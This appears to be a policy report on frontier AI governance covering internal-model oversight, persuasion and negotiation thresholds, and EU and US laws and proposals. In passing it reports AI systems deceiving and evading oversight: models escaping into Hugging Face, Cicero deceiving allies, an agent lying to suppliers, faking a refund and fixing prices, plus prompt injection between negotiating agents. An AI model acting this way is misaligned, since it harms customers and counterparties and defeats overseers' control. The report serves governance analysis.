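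However, the Hugging Face incident and the September escape both involved models in research environments, not in ordinary internal use. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage. These models may not have finished their safety training, and they can take vast numbers of actions without a person checking each one. In both cases, oversight that began only when employees got access would have come too late.

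The argument against starting earlier is that a company may train many versions of a model and discard most of them, so waiting for an outsider to approve each one would slow all research, including safety research. Testers also need to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do. Regulators would struggle to decide which experiments were important enough to examine, and companies would have to share some of their most valuable secrets.

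A workable rule could depend on the model's access to tools and the scale of the experiment. A small experiment with no tools would need little scrutiny, while a large run in which a frontier model can execute code would need a safety case before it starts. One safety case could cover many similar experiments, and the company could update it when it gives the models new permissions or learns of a failure. This would apply Anthropic's idea of a usage threshold to training as well as internal use.

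Existing policies address this risk only partly. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some internal use, in cases where a model might circumvent oversight. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model applies to high-stakes misalignment as well as automated research. The analysis gives outsiders useful information, but it could come out after an incident is over, since the Hugging Face intrusion lasted less than 30 days.

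OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December 2026, Transluce's staff have six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment and will disclose which of its requests for access OpenAI refused.

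OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can request redactions. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public will not see its findings on the kind of model that caused the Hugging Face incident.

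## Persuading, negotiating and planning at scale

An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, use what it learns in one to improve the next, and keep working towards the same goal for months. Some proposals therefore treat persuasion, negotiation and long-range planning as dangerous capabilities, although people use all three every day for ordinary purposes. Companies disagree about whether any of them should trigger stronger governance.

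### How each ability could cause harm

Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants. Negotiation gets someone to agree to a deal, even if their beliefs and wishes stay the same. Planning means choosing a series of steps towards a distant goal and revising them when something goes wrong. A model could be good at one and poor at the others, so each needs its own threat model.

A common worry about persuasion is that a government or campaign will use a model to talk privately with much of an electorate. Suppose 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 50,000. Each person who switches sides changes the gap by two votes, so the other campaign has to convert just over 25,000 people. If one conversation in a hundred produces a lasting switch, that takes about 2.5 million conversations. Few human campaigns could hold that many, but a model could if people agreed to talk to it. Opponents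 would not see these private conversations, so they could not easily answer the arguments made in them.

A company could use one system to bargain with all its suppliers, tenants or job applicants at once. The system would have a record of what everyone else had accepted, while each person would see only their own offer. Systems working for rival companies might also learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. A model outside human control could bargain for money, computing power and human help without any single deal looking unusual.

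Planning is dangerous mainly in combination with other abilities. In a cyberattack that lasts weeks, someone has to direct the work, respond to the defenders and keep track of what has worked. A model that could do this would remove the need for a skilled organiser. A misaligned model could also carry out sabotage over months, in small steps that each looked harmless.

### Cicero, a negotiator from 2022

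Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, combined persuasion, negotiation and planning in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and chose a plan, and a language model wrote messages to suit it. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

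Meta had tried to make Cicero honest with its allies, but Peter Park and colleagues later found cases of deception in the game records. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

Cicero showed that a machine could negotiate well against people, and that testers could score its performance. But the game Diplomacy has a short list of legal moves and an agreed way to win, which most real negotiations lack. Cicero could also only play the game, whereas today's general models can write a contract, search for a better supplier and send emails.

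### Which frameworks cover these abilities

After removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it would address the risk in other ways, including its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Long-range autonomy also has no threshold, because the framework lists it only as a Research Category.

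The EU's code of practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so OpenAI had to address the subject again in its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. The framework defines the danger as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and campaigns to undermine democracy. It sets no tiers for manipulation. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but not from manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

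Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in September 2025 and added a critical level for manipulation. In the current wording, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google would then require a safety case before general release. It recommends the same security for the model's weights as for models that reach its weapons-related level, reasoning that the slower pace of harm and society's ability to defend itself weigh against costlier security. Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

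The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025, though most frameworks still concentrate on weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for harmful manipulation, weapons and cyberattack under the company's own framework.

None of these companies has a separate threshold for negotiation, and planning appears mostly as part of other thresholds. In OpenAI's governance framework, a model reaches the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade detection. To reach the third tier, it must outperform the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and be even harder to monitor. A model that could run a year-long project but couldn't hide what it was doing would meet only part of either description.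 Requiring both abilities makes sense if the worry is a model that escapes control, but it leaves out a person who uses the model's planning ability to do harm.

### Experiments on persuasion

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 AI models to test how persuasive the models were. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

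Hause Lin and colleagues found that, before the 2024 US presidential election, a conversation with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. People whose opinions shift on a scale may not change their vote, but effects of this size would matter in a close election if a campaign could reach enough people.

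In both sets of experiments, the models persuaded people largely by giving them facts and evidence, according to Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. This is a problem for a threshold based on changed minds, because a model could cross it by teaching well. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, therefore distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt.

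The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. Some then had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In roughly half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. A comparison group instead read cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

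| Subject | The model compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more minds and got more people to back a petition | None detected |
| Investment | Changed more minds and got more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened existing views more |
| Health | Did worse at strengthening existing views when not told to manipulate | Changed more minds |

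On policy questions, the model was just as effective without instructions to manipulate. The frequency of manipulative language also did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A threshold for harmful manipulation therefore needs to measure both manipulative language and changed minds, because a model that rarely uses tactics such as guilt trips could still be very persuasive, and people can also change their minds in response to a good argument.

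The results also differed by country on every measure in every subject, so results from British volunteers may not apply to an election in India. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and the sums of money were small. In real life, people can close the chat window, but they may also talk to the same assistant every day for a year and come to trust it.

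Google used an earlier and smaller version of the experiment, with 610 people in the UK, to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical level. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google judged that the results were not close to its alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor. These results support Google's decision that the model was below the critical level, but a study of this size could easily miss an improvement of several percentage points.

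### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow zone

Google has not published a number for its threshold, but Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has proposed one. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red one requires developers to suspend development or release until they have reduced the risk. A model enters the yellow zone for persuasion when it succeeds in more than 60% of conversations.

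The institute tested ten models on 8,913 people. Each participant discussed three of nine topics, such as nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastic, and rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after. The institute instructed the models to push people away from their initial view while posing as helpful assistants. The success rate ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model above the yellow line.

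Yet Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the models it tested in the yellow zone. It based this rating largely on a second set of experiments, in which models tried to persuade another AI instead of a person. Eight of ten models had success rates above 60% when they argued against the AI's initial view. The AI was easier to persuade than people were, with an average success rate of 76% compared with 51%. The lab itself warns against using AI as a direct substitute for people in such tests.

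So the headline result is weak evidence that most models are dangerously persuasive to humans. The 60% line also has problems. A move from 2 to 3 counts as a success, just like a move from 2 to 9. The institute describes no control group, so some people may have changed their answers just because they thought about the question for longer. But outsiders can see these problems because the institute published a number and a method, which is an advantage over a threshold that depends on the word "substantially".

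The institute gives no result for the red zone, which concerns severe or autonomous mass manipulation. It says that a single conversation can't test for this and that researchers would need longer studies with many AI agents in real use.

In February 2026 the institute tested newer models but did not repeat the human trial. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that ten of them changed an AI's stated opinion in 82% to 99% of conversations. This matters more now that people use AI agents to buy and sell for them, because an easily persuaded agent could cost its owner money. The researchers also trained two small models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average change in their opinions by 62% and 49% without hurting their general abilities. This training safeguards the target of persuasion, so it could help even if the persuader is an open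 model that nobody controls.

### Bargains between AI agents

Shanghai AI Lab's tests measured only persuasion, since they involved no deal to reach. The largest negotiation experiment is a tournament that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2025. Entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. As in human negotiation, warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value.

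Some entrants also used prompt injection, writing text that gets the other side's AI to follow new instructions. This would not work on a person, so an agent's record against other agents doesn't show how well it would bargain with people. The tournament compared ways of instructing AI and did not test whether a more capable model gets better deals. A threshold for negotiation would need tests of models with different capabilities against both people and AI agents, with results for each type of opponent scored separately.

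### Tasks that last for weeks

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task a model can finish. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to models. It times the people, then fits a curve to the models' successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The symbol h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at just under an hour. As Liu and colleagues note, METR found that the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

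A working month is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour. At seven months per doubling, models would reach it in mid-2029. At AISI's faster estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, they would reach it in early 2028.

A one-month horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and a model may finish in hours what takes a person weeks. The horizon h is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for many purposes. If β is 1, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only a quarter of h. Software tasks also have clear goals and quick feedback, while someone running an influence campaign might wait weeks to find out whether a step had worked.

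Simulated businesses test planning more directly. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, a model runs a vending machine, starting with $500, and has to order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

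Later models have done better but have also behaved in some worrying ways. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a new version that simulates a full year. The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It lied to suppliers to get lower prices and falsely told a customer that it had sent a refund. In a version with competing machines, it organised the others to fix prices. The money was simulated and the instructions encouraged ruthlessness, but an owner could easily give a real agent similar instructions.

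These results make planning a better candidate for a threshold than it was in 2025, when a single early mistake could ruin a run. A developer could count a model as a reliable planner only if it completes a simulated project of several months in nine of ten attempts. This test would still measure only ability, and companies want agents that can finish long projects, so the threshold would need to trigger closer monitoring of what the agents do rather than limits on selling them.

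### Are these harms too slow or too hard to measure?

OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The most likely are the requirements that a harm be measurable and that it be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. There is a good case for both. A propaganda campaign takes time, so journalists, rival parties and technology companies can notice it and respond. No comparable response is possible once an epidemic has started. Testers can measure how far one conversation changes someone's opinion, but they can't measure how a million such conversations would affect a country, where people also hear from their families and from people who argue the opposite.

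Harm can build up gradually and still become very hard to reverse at a definite moment, which weakens the argument from slowness. An election, for example, takes place on a fixed day, and a country can rarely rerun it if investigators find manipulation three months later. Private conversations also leave little evidence for journalists to find. OpenAI could fix this part of its criteria by asking whether anyone would probably discover the harm in time to undo it, instead of how quickly it happens.

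OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release also doesn't suit open-weight models, because pre-release testing is the last chance to decide whether to release them. Even for closed models, a threshold could specify in advance how much monitoring a developer must do and who checks it.

Critics of OpenAI's criteria can partly answer the objection that persuasion is hard to measure. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion in 2024, so it once thought the ability measurable enough to grade. Weapons thresholds also rely on inferring the risk of a disaster from a safe test, and nobody knows how many attacks a better result in the Active Site trial would imply. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, in any domain. Few capabilities would qualify for a threshold if a vague link between tests and harm ruled them out.

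Persuasion is harder to restrict than weapons development because teachers, doctors and charities all have legitimate reasons to change people's minds, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a nerve agent. A developer that trained its model to be less persuasive would also make it worse at explaining why a vaccine is safe. This justifies lighter safeguards for persuasion than for weapons, but not having no threshold at all. Lighter safeguards could include identity checks for customers who want to contact very large numbers of people.

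### An illustrative threshold for large-scale negotiation

Negotiation is easier to measure than persuasion because testers can decide in advance what each side stands to gain. Suppose they tell a buyer to pay no more than $120 and a seller to accept no less than $80. The two have $40 to divide, and a price of $90 gives the buyer 75% of it. The following threshold, invented for illustration, is based on this kind of measurement.

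- **The test.** One thousand people bargain with the model over wages, rents and supply contracts, and keep part of what they win. They are in 20 separate groups of 50. In half the groups, the copies of the model share everything they learn with one another. In the other half, each copy works alone.
- **The comparison.** Another 300 people bargain with professional negotiators under the same rules.
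- **The threshold.** The model crosses it if the copies that share information win at least 10 percentage points more of the available value than the professionals do, and at least 5 points more than the copies that work alone. Both differences must be statistically significant.

The 5-point condition captures the danger of scale. The world already has many lawyers who bargain well, but a system that gains an advantage from talking to everyone at once is new. If individual results have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on this comparison would be about ±3 points, so the test could detect a 5-point difference. The margin would be wider if results varied a lot from group to group, since everyone in a group faces the same connected system.

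Crossing the threshold would warrant moderate oversight rather than a ban. The developer would verify the identity of any customer running more than 1,000 negotiations at once, make the agents disclose that they are AI, and keep records for competition and consumer authorities to inspect. Copies of the model bargaining with different people for the same customer could not share information without a regulator's approval. The same rules would apply to the developer's own negotiations. An independent body would run the test and review the results before the developer could publish the model's weights.

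The numbers are judgment calls, and the 10-point condition is the most debatable. Most tenants never face a professional negotiator, so a model that only matched one could still cost them a lot. A regulator could protect them by comparing the model with an ordinary landlord instead, but many harmless AI sales assistants might then cross the threshold too.

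## What laws require and what new laws would add

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none contains a capability threshold as specific as the ones companies have written for weapons or cyberattacks. Which developers the laws cover depends mostly on computing power and revenue, and each developer is left to set its own thresholds. Proposals from the second half of 2026 would give governments some of these decisions, and several would let a government stop a model.

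### Four laws and whom they cover

The EU's AI Act (2024) reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

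Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter covers weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It requires safeguards that keep systemic risks "acceptable", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares the code's wording with company policies. But the developer defines the risk tiers and decides which are unacceptable. METR's template for developers, *Safety Security Framework*, bases that decision on the company's own test results and threat modelling, and on the potential scale and probability of harm.

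Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the EU AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. So a developer's capability tiers have to satisfy a regulator, although the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

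The law does define catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
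- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's law sets a risk threshold and lists the routes to harm that count. It identifies the disasters a company should consider, but not the test score that should cause concern. Election manipulation isn't on the list, so a California developer can leave persuasion out of its framework, but a developer that signs the EU code must include it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated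 changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

### One developer under all four

Suppose an invented company called Fennimore trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 40 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

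6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Fennimore passes the EU's threshold about a fifth of the way through. To sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. None of the three American laws applies yet.

The company then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26 and makes it a frontier developer in California. But Fennimore earned only $420 million in 2025, so it does not count as a large one when it releases the model in September 2026. It must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't need a framework or any capability thresholds, even though its revenue has no bearing on what the model can do.

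In 2026 Fennimore's revenue reaches $600 million, so in January 2027 it becomes a large developer. Its staff consider two drafts of a weapons threshold. In the strict draft, a model crosses the threshold if novices using it complete a safe laboratory task at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. The lenient draft requires at least three times as often. A trial then finds that novices with Fennimore's model succeed 2.5 times as often.

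Under the strict draft, Fennimore has to add the safeguards it promised. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, because the law penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Under the lenient draft, the same result doesn't require Fennimore to add any safeguards. California's law does not specify which draft is right, so a company takes on more legal risk by promising more. An Illinois auditor who checked only whether Fennimore had kept its promises would pass it under the lenient draft.

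A $1 million penalty would also be less than 0.2% of Fennimore's revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be about $18 million, and the Commission could ask why the company chose three times instead of two.

### Compute as a first filter

Developers need to know whether a law applies to them before they build a model. A threshold based on training compute makes this possible because developers know the figure in advance, and it can be checked against records of cloud bills and chip purchases. It also exempts the thousands of universities and small firms that could never afford a training run that large. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. If developers who exceed the threshold only have to run tests,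 wrongly including a harmless model places little burden on its developer.

Missing a dangerous model is the worse error for a compute threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model has 37 billion parameters active at a time and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks.

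This will happen more often as training gets more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's illustrative example, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, below California's threshold. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold as well. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models also exceed any fixed threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to work.

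Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. He wrote that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less of the companies above it.

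A revenue threshold can miss a start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before it has sold anything. Investors valued one such company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. Under SB 53, a company like this would not count as large until its revenue passed $500 million, even if it used its best model only to build the next one.

Compute is still useful as a filter if a regulator can add models that it misses. The European Commission has that power. Under SB 53, a state agency instead recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, starting in 2027, and the legislature would have to act on them. A dangerous model trained with little compute could be in use for a long time before that happened.

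### Putting California's law into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the idea behind SB 53 to an earlier California policy report. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims. This approach is meant to ease the dilemma of when to regulate, since acting too early may entrench bad policy and acting too late may leave people unprotected.

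The report finds that much depends on choices California makes at the start, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for capability thresholds. Nobody could show that a company had broken its framework if it had committed only to "consider" whether a model gave "significant" help with weapons. If officials accept frameworks like that in the first year, they will find it hard to ask for more detail later.

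Singer and colleagues also describe SB 53 as a critical first step and say more steps should follow. They say California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the worry about missing information. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether an incident like that is reportable depends on how officials read the deception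 category. The EU code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out.

The report's own list of contributors reflects the shortage of evaluators. Since finishing work on it, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California emergency services office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that companies, regulators and independent reviewers are recruiting from the same small group of experts, though they don't discredit the findings.

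### Proposals from the companies

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models with capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, and adding revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. The spending threshold would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales, which a revenue threshold alone would miss. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

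Under this plan, developers would report on risk at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that can choose its own evaluator may pick a lenient one, so Anthropic also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training as well as releases, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the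 next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The waiting period would cover research use inside the company, which release rules do not cover. Two or three months would give evaluators time to study a model while it was still the company's best. The wait would not help much if they found something alarming but had no power to extend it.

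Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a law requiring government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release. Governments would also limit autonomous AI research, with tighter rules as people give the AI more independence. Legislators would create powers in advance for other capabilities that might prove too dangerous to leave to companies. Under these powers, a government could first demand information or more testing, then impose conditions on release, and finally restrict access to computing power or bring the technology under stronger public control.

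Microsoft also wants a discussion about whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities outright. Unlike the companies' own thresholds, such a ban would apply however good the safeguards were. The strongest candidates would be abilities that have little peaceful use and that developers can avoid creating. Finding software flaws would be a poor candidate because defenders need the same skill.

### Federal hazard levels

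*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a plan published in November with no named author, sets out in more detail who should define danger. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies draw up a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. Agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

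The framework borrows from two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to whether an accident could have significant effects beyond the site, across the site or only close by. Officials start by comparing the amount of each radioactive material with a published quantity. Biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4, depend more on expert judgment about how easily a germ spreads, how severe a disease it causes and what the laboratory plans to do with it.

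AI is much more like the biological case. Its closest equivalent to a quantity of material is compute, which is a poor guide to danger. But a germ's properties are fairly stable, while a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools, so a hazard level for AI would need an expiry date or a rule about when to test again.

Even so, a common scale would fix the problem that Fennimore's two drafts illustrate. The government would have chosen the number, so the two drafts could not both be right. A common scale would also make companies easier to compare. But six months is very little time to settle numbers that the companies have avoided giving since 2023.

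Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and review safeguards during a model's development. The framework compares them to the examiners at large banks and to the Pentagon staff who oversee work in weapons factories. The examiners would be limited to national security and have no role in business decisions or content moderation. The framework doesn't explicitly let them halt a release, and its civil penalties for hiding serious risks appear only in the part on military and intelligence AI.

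### Congress and the White House

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking those steps.

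A duty of care needs no list of capabilities, so it can cover dangers that nobody predicted. But a developer would not know exactly what the duty required until the secretary or a court had decided some cases. Published thresholds could help, since a company that ignored its own would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably.

Other members of Congress proposed more direct controls. A House bill introduced after the Hugging Face incident would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

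In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, announced six principles for regulating frontier AI. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) presents them as a guide for both legislation and executive action. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Continuous testing would account for improvements to a model after its release, which a single test beforehand can't do.

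The White House has relied on voluntary agreements. It finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a published test of weapons knowledge could end up in a model's training data. But while the whole framework is secret, outsiders can't tell what test result would lead the government to object.

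On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord has no special threshold for AI that surpasses people. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will have little to measure the companies against when they start.

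The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Capabilities that could cause catastrophe, plus revenue and spending | A government agency, with evidence from independent evaluators | Blocked or deterred releases |
| Amodei, November | Risky training, or a much stronger model about to help build its successor | Government, informed by embedded evaluators | Blocked training, or a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
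| Microsoft, December | A model at the frontier, or more autonomous AI research | Governments | Testing before release, then graduated limits |
| Hazard levels, November | The model's place on a federal scale | Federal agencies and embedded examiners | Safeguards fixed for each level |
| Senate draft, September | Failure to take reasonable steps against harm | The commerce secretary, under one option | Blocked releases |
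| Sanders bill, September | Superintelligence | Congress, with a new department to enforce the ban | A permanent ban |
| White House accord, September | Signing the accord | Companies and their outside auditors | No legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise |

### The power to stop a model

These proposals disagree most about what happens when a test goes badly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework built around a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

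The rule's effectiveness would then depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose five companies each release four important models a year, and one CAISI team needs six weeks to evaluate each model. A single team could finish about eight of the 20 evaluations, and developers could release the other 12 models without a result. Three teams would be just enough if the releases were evenly spaced. Making developers wait for the result would prevent this, but an understaffed agency could then delay a harmless model for months.

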